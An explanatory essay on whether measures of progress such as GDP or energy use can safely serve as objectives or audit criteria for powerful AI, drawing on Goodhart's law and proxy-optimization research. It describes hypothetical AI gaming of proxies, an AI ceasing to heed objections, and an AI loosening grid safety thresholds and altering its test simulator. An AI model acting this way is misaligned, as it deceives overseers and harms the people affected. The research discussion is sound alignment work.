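# Measures of Civilizational Progress as Objectives and Audit Criteria for Powerful AI

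## What it means to give an AI a measure of progress

A measure of progress is a number, or a small set of numbers, that people use to judge whether a society is getting better. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Others track energy use, years of life, reported happiness, or the wealth one generation leaves to the next. Economists and statisticians designed most of these to describe and compare countries. Whether such a number could also guide or check a powerful AI is a newer question. It is also harder, because an AI that plans on the scale of an economy may find ways of changing the number that no finance ministry would think of.

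### An AI in charge of taxes

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in simulation. They built a model of the US economy, trained its simulated households on survey records of how real ones spend and work, and put a large language model in charge of income tax. The language model proposed tax policies, ran them through the simulator and chose one based on the results. When the researchers asked it for higher GDP, it generally chose lower and flatter taxes. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.89% higher and total hours worked were 13.29% higher than when the same language model set taxes without the simulator. Output per hour was therefore about 4% lower.

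In the second run, the researchers changed only the objective, asking the language model to raise social welfare. It chose higher and more progressive taxes. Welfare in the final year was 34.40% higher, hours worked were 12.39% lower and GDP was 11.11% lower. In the paper's household model, utility rises with consumption, rises faster for those who have little, and falls with every hour worked. GDP includes what is produced in that hour but leaves out the utility the worker loses by working it.

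In these runs, the AI could change only taxes. An AI with more control over a country would have easier ways to raise GDP, because GDP leaves out unpaid work. The economist Paul Samuelson used to illustrate this with a man who marries his maid. The housework still gets done, but her wage stops, so GDP falls. Goodhart and Goodhart, in *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth*, describe the reverse case. If a homemaker takes a job and the family hires a childminder, the country has three paid jobs where it had one, but perhaps no more welfare. They cite an official estimate that unpaid household work in the UK was worth £1.24 trillion in 2016, or 63% of GDP. At that valuation, an AI that got every household to pay its neighbours for the cooking and childcare it now does itself could raise GDP by more than half without any more of that work being done.

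### Optimizers, proxies and Goodhart's law

The language model in the tax experiment is an *optimizer*, a system that searches for actions or policies that score highest on a given measure. *Optimization pressure* is how hard and how widely an optimizer searches for higher scores. The experiment varied this pressure by having the same model pursue the same goal twice, once on its own judgement and once with a simulator to try things out in. *Defining optimization* notes that theorists have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimizing system. *The ground of optimization* proposes one that includes both the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it changes. This definition suits an AI that runs an economy, because the AI is also part of that economy and its own purchases count towards GDP.

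GDP is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really value. Proxies tend to become less reliable when they are used as targets. This is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who also co-wrote the GDP article. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account reposted online, traces the law to the early 1970s, when central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the definitions that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based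 it on only limited observations. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for the error in it. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, the top scorers will tend to be lucky as well as good.
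- *Extremal*: pressure carries the proxy to values nobody has observed, where its old relationship to the goal may not hold.
- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering the grades.
- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own learn what the metric is and work to it.

The regressional mechanism can be severe when some errors are much larger than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the optimizer's estimates of them are off by about $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and the estimates of those are off by about $100. Every estimate is right on average. But an optimizer that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because at least one bad action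 is usually overestimated by enough to rank above all the good ones.

The tax experiment has a weakness of this kind. The AI raised GDP mainly by getting people to work longer, but the simulator predicted changes in a household's hours poorly. In the test years, its typical error was 94% as large as the spread of the changes, hardly better than guessing the average change for everyone. Some of the 8.89% may therefore come from a flaw in the simulator that the search found. Mi and colleagues could not check the result in a real economy.

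### Three uses of one number

So far GDP has served as an *objective*, a measure that the AI is built or told to maximise. This is the most demanding use because an optimizer seeks the worlds that score highest, so the measure must rank those worlds correctly, however strange they are. A good record in ordinary years does little to show that it will. Arbital gives the example of an AI that maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but covering the world in microscopic smiling faces would produce the most. In the same way, a country that becomes a better place to live may well see its GDP rise, but the country with the highest possible GDP is not necessarily a good place to live.

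A *constraint* sets a floor that the AI may not push a measure below while it pursues another goal. If the welfare-seeking AI had been required to keep GDP within 5% of its baseline, it could not have chosen its policy, which lowered GDP by 11.11%. GDP can serve as a constraint even if it ranks extreme worlds poorly, because the AI gains nothing from raising GDP far above the floor. But somebody must be able to justify a limit of 5% rather than 10%, preferably by identifying something that fails beyond that limit, such as the state's ability to pay for hospitals. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose safeguards of this sort for several dimensions of well-being at once, so that a gain in one cannot hide a serious loss in another.

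Goodhart's law also applies to floors. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection pressure as a floor, with a regulator permitting only states of the world where the metric M is at least some threshold c. Arbital gives the example of a rule that banks must hold 3% capital reserves. Accountants rearrange the balance sheet until it shows the highest reserves the law allows, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether the bank is sound. If the GDP floor got in the way of an AI's other goals, the AI could meet it by turning unpaid housework into paid work, which GDP counts.

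An *audit criterion* is a measure that others use to judge an AI's effects but that is not used to train or reward the AI. GDP had this role during the welfare run. The AI received no credit for GDP or hours, but the researchers recorded both, so they could see the losses that came with the extra welfare. A *held-out indicator* is one that someone deliberately keeps out of the objective so that it can reveal harm. Even a crude indicator can do this, provided the AI can change its reading only by changing the economy. An AI that also helped the statistics office estimate prices would make GDP unreliable for this purpose, even if it never changed a tax rate.

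In February 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed something like an audit criterion for AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies which announce their own milestones in artificial general intelligence are engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark is a world economy growing at 10%. The proposal makes some sense, because a company can write its own test more easily than it can fake world growth. But investment is part of GDP, so a boom in data-centre construction raises the figure before anyone gets any use out of the data centres.

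Auditors can also have a motive to overlook manipulation. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the outcome by the people they regulate. A government that had staked its reputation on an AI-run economy would have the same motive.

### What "progress" can mean

People disagree about what measures of progress should track. Progress can mean more power over nature, measured by energy use and economic output. It can mean better lives, measured by welfare indices and surveys of life satisfaction. It can mean more freedom, measured as *capability* or *empowerment*. Capability, in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, is a person's real freedom to achieve states and activities that they have reason to value. Empowerment is a computable measure of how much an agent's own actions can determine what happens next. Progress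 can also mean more knowledge, which can be assessed by *open-endedness*, the property of a process that keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Finally, it can mean a wider range of possible futures, assessed by wealth accounts, which record what remains for later generations, and by *option value*, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until people know more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* separates theories that rest on a single value, such as freedom, happiness or the realisation of human capabilities, from theories that accept several values with no common scale. Defenders of the second kind must also show that the values support one another or at least do not clash. In eighteenth-century France, Turgot and Condorcet thought that scientific discovery and political freedom supported each other. The Roots of Progress essay *What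 is progress?* defends a modern version of this view. It distinguishes growth in people's means, such as technology, wealth and organisation, from improvement in how their lives go, and holds that over the long run the first leads to the second.

The choice of measure matters because that link can break, so an AI that maximised output or knowledge would not necessarily bring about the rest. The link is a regularity observed in a period when no single optimizer was targeting one side of it, and Goodhart's law applies to such regularities. In the tax experiment, an ordinary change in the tax schedule was enough to move output and welfare in opposite directions.

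Designers who settle on "better lives" as the measure must still choose a formula for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, a 2022 system that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Simulated workers learn to maximise their own utility after tax, while a simulated planner learns to set tax rates that maximise social welfare. In a simple one-period economy, the planner arrives at the tax schedule that economic theory already gives as the best. In more complex settings, it finds schedules that the theory does not, but how good they look depends on the designers' formula for welfare. One formula adds up utilities with more weight on people with low incomes, and another multiplies equality by productivity.

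### Four questions for any measure

*What does it leave out?* GDP omits more than unpaid work. The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Beyond GDP* also lists the depletion of nature, which new international accounting standards will cover, and notes that GDP does include the trade in illicit drugs. Omissions matter more when a measure is optimized than when it is read as a statistic, because an optimizer loses no score by using up what the measure leaves out and will use up as much of it as the score requires.

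*What does the measure's maximum look like?* GDP might be highest in a country where everyone works for pay through most of their waking hours and pays others for all care of children and the old. A measure with a maximum like that fails as an objective, though it may still be useful as a constraint or in an audit.

The most direct way to corrupt a measure's readings is to change the record without changing what it describes. Subtler ways exploit how the measurement works. Goodhart and Goodhart note that statisticians often judge services by their inputs because output is hard to measure. Extra spending on such services can then pass for extra output. People may also manufacture whatever earns the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras.

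A measure of progress depends on who is counted. The economist Diane Coyle observed that GDP does not measure how income is distributed or what people will be able to consume in future (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2025). The UK economy grew by 0.1% at the end of 2024, and most people may have gained nothing from it. Some would include more than humanity. The Roots of Progress quotes the biologist David Graber, who valued a wild and healthy planet above human happiness. By his standard, nearly everything people do is the reverse of progress. An AI cannot settle such a dispute by measuring more carefully.

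### Whether to hand over a measure at all

Some people think an explicit measure is unavoidable. Ruan and colleagues argue that modern economies optimise what they measure, and that most AI systems already optimise narrow proxies such as engagement, productivity or financial return. On this view, declining to choose a measure leaves those proxies in place while AI extends their reach. Ruan and colleagues propose making human flourishing a main criterion of success.

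The diagnosis is fair, and it makes "no measure" hard to defend as a neutral default. But it is weaker support for building the better measure into the AI. Today's proxies limit one another, because a firm that chases engagement runs into rivals, regulators and customers who can leave. A very capable system pursuing a single official measure might meet much less resistance. Ruan and colleagues are also cautious about this. They describe flourishing as a "governing objective function", but they say that their scheme is not a ready-made reward function, that nobody has yet calibrated its weights and that it still needs field trials.

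Others hold that nobody should give a powerful AI any measure to maximise. Arbital argues that improving the measure adds less safety than one would hope, because a stronger search finds smaller errors. Making the AI unsure what people value is not enough either. Suppose its designers define human values by some fact about human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it listens when people object. Once it has scanned a brain and concluded that the definition favours giving everyone heroin, it learns nothing new from their objections and no longer has a reason to listen. Arbital therefore looks to approaches such as *mild optimization*, which limits how hard the AI searches, or strategies that stay close to what people have already approved.

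As Arbital acknowledges, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which this argument holds. Garrabrant gave a case where it fails. If the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and jointly follow a bell curve, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to score high on the goal, even though the result is a little worse than expected. Whether the argument applies therefore depends largely on whether a measure's errors stay modest at the extremes, which has to be checked for each measure. An AI with no stated measure also learns from proxies, perhaps human approval or examples of good conduct.

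The two sides disagree most about objectives. Someone who accepts all of Arbital's argument can still want outsiders to monitor GDP or life expectancy, and much of what Ruan and colleagues propose is appraisal and monitoring. Both sides face the difficulty of keeping an audit criterion separate from training. If a developer adjusts an AI after every bad audit until the results improve, the criterion becomes an objective, because the adjustments push the AI to score well on the audit.

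## Why maximising an incomplete measure can do harm

Whether a measure is safe to use as an objective depends on which world scores highest on it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this question in a simplified world where nobody misreads or falsifies anything. The measure is accurate about everything it covers, so all the harm comes from what it leaves out.

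### How the optimizer uses up what the measure omits

In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, such as income, health or free time. Each feature has a minimum value. *True utility* measures how good the whole state is, and it increases with every feature. The proxy increases with some of the features and does not depend on the others, which are called *unmentioned*. Increasing any feature uses resources, and the total used must stay within a limit.

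Suppose free time is unmentioned, and the optimizer has reached the highest possible proxy score with free time still above its floor. It could then take three steps:

1. Cut free time slightly, which leaves the proxy score where it was.
2. Recover the part of the budget that this free time was using.
3. Spend it on income, which raises the proxy score.

So the score was not the highest possible. The same reasoning applies to every feature the proxy omits, so when the proxy is at its maximum, all of them must be at their lowest possible values. This is true no matter how much people value free time or how little income an hour of it buys.

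Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. Utility ends up below its starting level whichever two features the designers choose.

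The proof assumes that every feature competes for the same budget. Health does not always compete with output, because sick workers produce less. An AI that maximised GDP would therefore keep workers as healthy as production required, but it would have no reason to keep them healthier than that or to treat people who will never work again. The proof also assumes that the optimizer can reduce every feature to its minimum, which no government has had the power to do.

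### A worked example

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. Neither feature can fall below 0. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when each feature uses half the resource (10) and so reaches about 3.32.

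Beauty is hard to measure, so suppose the designers use happiness alone as the proxy. Happiness is highest when beauty is 0. Beauty then uses 1 of the 20 (because 2^0 = 1), happiness gets the other 19, and x comes to about 4.25. True utility is also 4.25, about a third less than the best state offers. An optimizer that starts from (3, 3) might take this route:

| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True utility |
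|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spends the unused budget | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Gives up one unit of beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gives up a second unit | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Gives up the last unit | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first move helps, because the starting state used only 16 of the 20. After that, each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, and the last adds less than 0.08.

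If people start from (2, 2), they end at the same point but gain slightly, because their true utility was only 4. The proxy, the limit and the optimizer are the same in both cases, so whether maximising does harm depends on how much of the unmentioned feature people had at the start.

Neth defines the loss from using a proxy as the highest possible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. In this example, the loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. Finding and maximising the true function is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than this loss.

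### When the proxy's maximum is worse than the present

Driving a feature to its floor is not always bad, so the theorem needs another condition to show harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose *compactness*. This requires that, among the states the budget allows if the floors are ignored, those with at least a given level of utility form a closed and bounded set, whatever the level. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the state either unaffordable or worse than that level. Under this condition, maximising the proxy can push utility below any given level if the floor of a feature the proxy omits is low enough. If beauty in Neth's example could fall to −10, the optimizer would finish with true utility of about −5.7.

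Neth finds this condition too weak because the outcome depends on how low the floors are. The start from (2, 2) satisfies compactness, but people still gain because beauty cannot go below 0. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state is worse than some level m, then every affordable state has utility of at least m. Without the floors, the set of these states is unbounded, so it is not compact. For example, an S-shaped curve can squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The optimizer then affects people in the same way, even though compactness now fails.

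Neth puts two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends in a loss.

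Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than the 6 that (3, 3) is worth but more than the 4 that the other starting point is worth.

These conditions also require less of a theory of welfare. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only a way to identify the best states, so somebody who doubts that welfare has a numerical scale can still apply them. To test a proposed measure of progress, an evaluator can check whether it omits something whose complete loss would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained in return. In a rich country, free time is probably such an omission from GDP. A very poor country may be closer to the (2, 2) case, where pursuing output alone still helps.

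These results describe where the optimizer ends up and assume nothing about its route, so they don't show when true utility will fall. It might rise for decades first, or fall from the first day. The basic model also leaves out uncertainty, rival agents and outside events. But it covers more proxies than it first seems to, because the theorem about floors requires only that the proxy rise with the features it counts. If designers care about x but measure y because the two have so far moved together, the optimizer will still give up x to get more y.

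### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

Real measures contain errors as well as omissions. The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish call for different remedies.

The *regressional* kind comes from noise. *Embedded Agency (2019)* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will usually play less well than their height suggests. A selector who knows how well height predicts ability can correct for this by lowering the predictions for the tallest candidates.

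*Extremal* failure is harder to correct, because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at high values. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so its readings no longer track the damage. In Neth's example, too, more happiness means more utility while the budget has slack, but soon after the budget is spent, it means less utility.

In a *causal* failure, acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a planner may correctly identify the windiest sites but build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

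The *adversarial* kind needs another party, like the cobra breeders who collected the bounty, but no one has to offer that party a reward. Suppose an AI picks the regional plan with the highest forecast effect on GDP, and a road builder knows which forecasts are inflated. The builder can get its roads into those plans, and the AI will then tend to pick plans that include them.

### Why rare, very large errors matter most

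How much error harms a search depends on how often the error is huge. In Garrabrant's bell-curve case, searching harder still produces better results on the goal, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate how much better in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, the goal accounts, on average, for a fixed share of each extra point of proxy score. That share is the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is half when the variances are equal.

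Some errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of its error. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of the weak law. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the goal back to the average it would have without selection. "Catastrophic" in this paper therefore means only that the selection achieves nothing.

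Maximising a proxy can do actual harm when its error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a case where large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the threshold for selection on the proxy rises, the expected goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a somewhat lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value if the tail shrinks as the cube of the error, and to about an eighth if it shrinks as the fourth power. Designers therefore need to know where large errors occur as well as how often.

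GDP is probably subject to rare errors large enough to worry about. Most policies change GDP by a few percent, and errors in the statistics are about that size or smaller. But the scheme described earlier, of paying neighbours for housework, would produce a far larger error, and a search over enough policies would find it.

### Over-optimization in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced them with a large "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. They used the gold model's preferences to train smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model to score well on the proxies. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. If the proxies' only error had been independent bell-curve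 noise, the gold score would have kept rising, so the fall must have come from a different kind of noise or another kind of Goodhart failure.

Gao and colleagues found a formula for these curves under *best-of-n*, a method of optimization that generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far a distribution of behaviour has moved from its starting point. The gain in gold score was close to d(α − βd), where α and β are constants for a given proxy. This gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. They fitted the formula on runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

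Larger proxies and more training data made the decline less severe. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a small one, and the peak came at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. This is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a given measure sooner, but both models are tiny by present standards and neither searched for loopholes.

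Later work looked for ways to prevent the decline. In 2024, Karwowski and colleagues studied Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning and, as Neth reports, proposed stopping training early. According to Kwa and colleagues, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) concludes that penalising changes in an AI's actions can be ineffective, and that it is better to penalise changes in the situations the AI brings about. This makes sense for an AI that runs an economy, since the number of unusual actions it takes may not indicate how much it changes the country.

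### Remedies and what they must observe

*Early stopping* lets the optimizer pursue the proxy until things get worse. People then halt it, look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. Neth points out that even this can be difficult, because harm may appear years after its cause, and a natural disaster or a hostile actor may lower welfare while the AI is helping. Early stopping also requires that the AI let people switch it off.

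Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that optimization should be limited in advance. They argue that nobody can predict the point where further optimization becomes harmful, because that would require a formal description of the true goal, and that waiting for visible harm risks an irreversible loss of control. This is a good reason not to rely on early stopping alone, but it doesn't establish where the limit should be. They also consider harmful over-optimization the plausible default for general-purpose AI, but that depends on the tails of the measure's error distribution, which by their own argument nobody can measure.

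In *soft maximization*, the AI maximises the proxy multiplied by a pressure setting λ, minus the KL divergence from some baseline behaviour, so a low λ keeps it close to the baseline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that if designers convey any information about what they want, however little, some combination of proxy and λ beats the baseline on average, provided the equally good baseline policies sometimes differ in their results. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that a suitable λ exists, but finding it still requires some measurement of true utility.

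Kwa and colleagues explain why heavy-tailed errors can defeat the KL penalty. Suppose that under the baseline the chance of a score above t is 1 in t². An AI could behave normally 99% of the time and otherwise pick actions that score above 1,000. This would raise its average score by about 10, with a penalty of about 0.08. If it instead picked actions that score above a million once in 100,000 times, the average gain would again be about 10, but the penalty would be only about 0.00015. The penalty for the same gain keeps shrinking as the exploits become rarer and more extreme. Capping the reward prevents this, so an AI that gets no credit for growth beyond some level is safer in this respect.

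Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for text that Starling 7B, the larger of the two, would score very highly. A model that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would incur a penalty of over 13 for a gain of about 0.03. The loophole was therefore of little use there, though an economic measure could behave differently.

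A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. For any kind of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, even if nobody has identified that harm.

However, a quantilizer's safety depends on its baseline. If one ordinary policy in 100,000 leads to disaster, a 1% quantilizer may choose such a policy up to once in 1,000 times, and over 100 independent decisions the risk can approach 10%. The designers must know what an ordinary action is and how often ordinary actions go badly wrong. Governments have such records for tax changes, but not for policies that only an AI could devise. Quantilizing also doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies to picking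 at random from all options above a threshold, so with heavy-tailed error a very small q gives up the baseline's safety and gains nothing on average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies, since a policy that scores misleadingly well on one may not do so on another. This works best when the proxies' errors are independent. Adding income, health and schooling to one objective leaves fewer features out, but the optimizer still drives the omitted ones to their minimum. Someone must be able to measure every feature whose loss would matter. An indicator outside the objective can show a loss but does not stop the optimizer from causing it.

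*Revising the proxy* as conditions change is supported by the strongest theorem but has the most demanding requirements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small increase in happiness uses four times the resources of the same increase in beauty, so beauty is four times as sensitive and the AI should trade happiness for it. If people keep resetting the proxy to the most and least sensitive features, and the AI holds all the others constant, the state converges to the best one. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

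In a less demanding version, people list only the features they currently care about most and revise the list before the AI has changed the world much. This guarantees improvement while the changes are small, but only if the AI wastes nothing, so that it reduces an unlisted feature only when that is necessary to increase a listed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without this assumption, the choice with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the AI off at once.

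### Whether a slightly wrong measure is catastrophic

GDP omits a great deal, but some researchers think that maximising even a nearly perfect measure would end in disaster if it were pushed far enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives the example of a future that keeps every human value except the dislike of boredom, and so might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever.

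Marklund and colleagues make a formal case for this view. They estimate how much information designers must supply before a highly capable AI can safely maximise a fixed objective about outcomes. It is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes designers must list before the list includes one the AI can reach. For an AI that writes software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. In their model, an AI that acted at random would be harmless, because causing a disaster requires competence. They imagine a capable AI rewarded for reducing power cuts on an electricity grid. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator used to test its code.

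The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This describes human welfare poorly, since people who want free time at one income probably also want it at a slightly higher one. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number stays enormous if outcomes in the same group are about equally hard to reach. But a capable AI may nearly always be able to reach a broad group, such as all the futures in which people still have free evenings, and in that case the multiplier falls to about one.

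Small errors in a measure can still have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable final goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent earns the most proxy reward on average by staying there and never reaching the goal. Output and wealth are also means to other goals, so a measure that gives them even a little credit for their own sake could have the same effect.

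Joe Carlsmith doubts that the general argument is airtight. Its supporters still have to explain when and why the correlation between a slightly wrong measure and the right one breaks down. As usually stated, the argument also applies to differences between people. No two people have identical values, so each would have to regard a future optimized for the other's values as close to worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that if they had the power to optimize the future. If he is right, some differences in values would not ruin the future, and it would help to know which ones.

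Part of the dispute is whether the level of optimization that would be fatal depends on the goal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines, without taking a side, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", ends in human extinction. In this form, virtually every goal has some fatal level of optimization, but the level may differ from goal to goal. A better measure could then have a much higher fatal level, possibly beyond what any real AI can reach. A stronger claim is that one level of optimization is fatal for virtually every goal. If that were true, improving the measure would be of little use once AI passed that level.

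Kovarik and colleagues also list conditions a model must meet to test the usual argument for extinction risk from AI. The model must not include concepts such as "human" and "happy" as basic elements, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. The AI must be able to take apart nearly anything in its environment, human extinction must be a possible outcome, and the AI must have some way around its restrictions. Neth's example fails the first condition because happiness is one of its two numbers. It can show that maximising a measure would leave people worse off, but not that it would kill them. A model that met every condition might be too complex for anyone to solve.

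## Energy and output as measures of a civilization

The simplest measures of progress are measures of scale, such as power use, city size and the output of goods. Scale is easier to measure than welfare, and over the past two centuries the two have mostly grown together. An AI that maximised scale could increase it without improving welfare, because these measures omit most of what makes scale useful to people.

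### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter. He sorted civilizations into three types by energy use. Type I was close to humanity's own level at the time, Type II commanded the output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale, usually written as

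K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Types I, II and III then stand at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules, an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that figure is about 13.3, so K is 0.73.

K is logarithmic, so ten times as much power raises it by 0.1, whether the extra power runs hospitals or is wasted. Reaching Type I would take about 500 times the power humanity uses today. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) extrapolates the trend since 1975 and finds that humanity would reach it around the year 2500, which implies that power use would grow by about 1.3% a year.

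Astronomers might detect a distant civilization's power use without knowing what the power is for, so a scale that ignores purpose suits them. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) suggests that the scale has lasted because of this focus on detectability, and advises against taking its energy values literally. But ignoring purpose is a defect in a measure of progress. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that a civilization that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that puts equal power into sophisticated computation. The scale also misses gains in efficiency. According to Gurses, the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950. K does not reflect this gain, and data centres accounted for only 0.7% of the world's energy supply in 2025. Gurses proposes an index that includes efficiency as well as power, but it counts operations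 regardless of what they compute.

An AI that maximised K could overheat the Earth, because nearly all the power people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) treats this heat as a constraint on how far energy use can grow on a habitable planet. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a Type I civilization that generated its 10^16 watts on Earth from nuclear fuel would add about 8% to that. A simple radiation-balance estimate gives a warming of about 5°C, before any feedback from ice, clouds or water vapour.

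A more capable optimizer would try to capture the Sun's whole output. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of it, so leaving that light alone would lower K by about 0.00000000002. A pure maximizer would take the light anyway, for the reason Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give: the score would rise slightly, with nothing to offset the gain. A constraint that protected the Earth's sunlight would therefore save everyone who depends on it while barely lowering K.

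### Morris's index and the Seshat databank

The historian Ian Morris built a broader index to explain why Western societies came to dominate the world. *Social Development* (Morris, 2010) scores the most developed parts of East and West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on four traits: energy capture per person, organization (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. The society that did best on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other score is proportional. Americans used about 230,000 kilocalories of food, fuel and raw materials per person per day in 2000, which earned them 250 points for energy capture. The Japanese used 104,000 and earned 113.

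Morris gives the traits equal weight because he sees no good reason to favour one. He argues that the choice of traits matters little, since most of them have risen and fallen together for most of history, and energy alone would give a similar picture. But he also reports that they grew at very different rates in the twentieth century. The largest city quadrupled in size, war-making capacity grew fifty-fold and information technology eighty-fold, while energy capture per person rose only about two and a half times. If each trait scores 250 points in 2000, the leading societies of 1900 had about 100 points for energy and 63 for cities, but only 5 for war and 3 for information. By 2000, war and information made up half of the available points.

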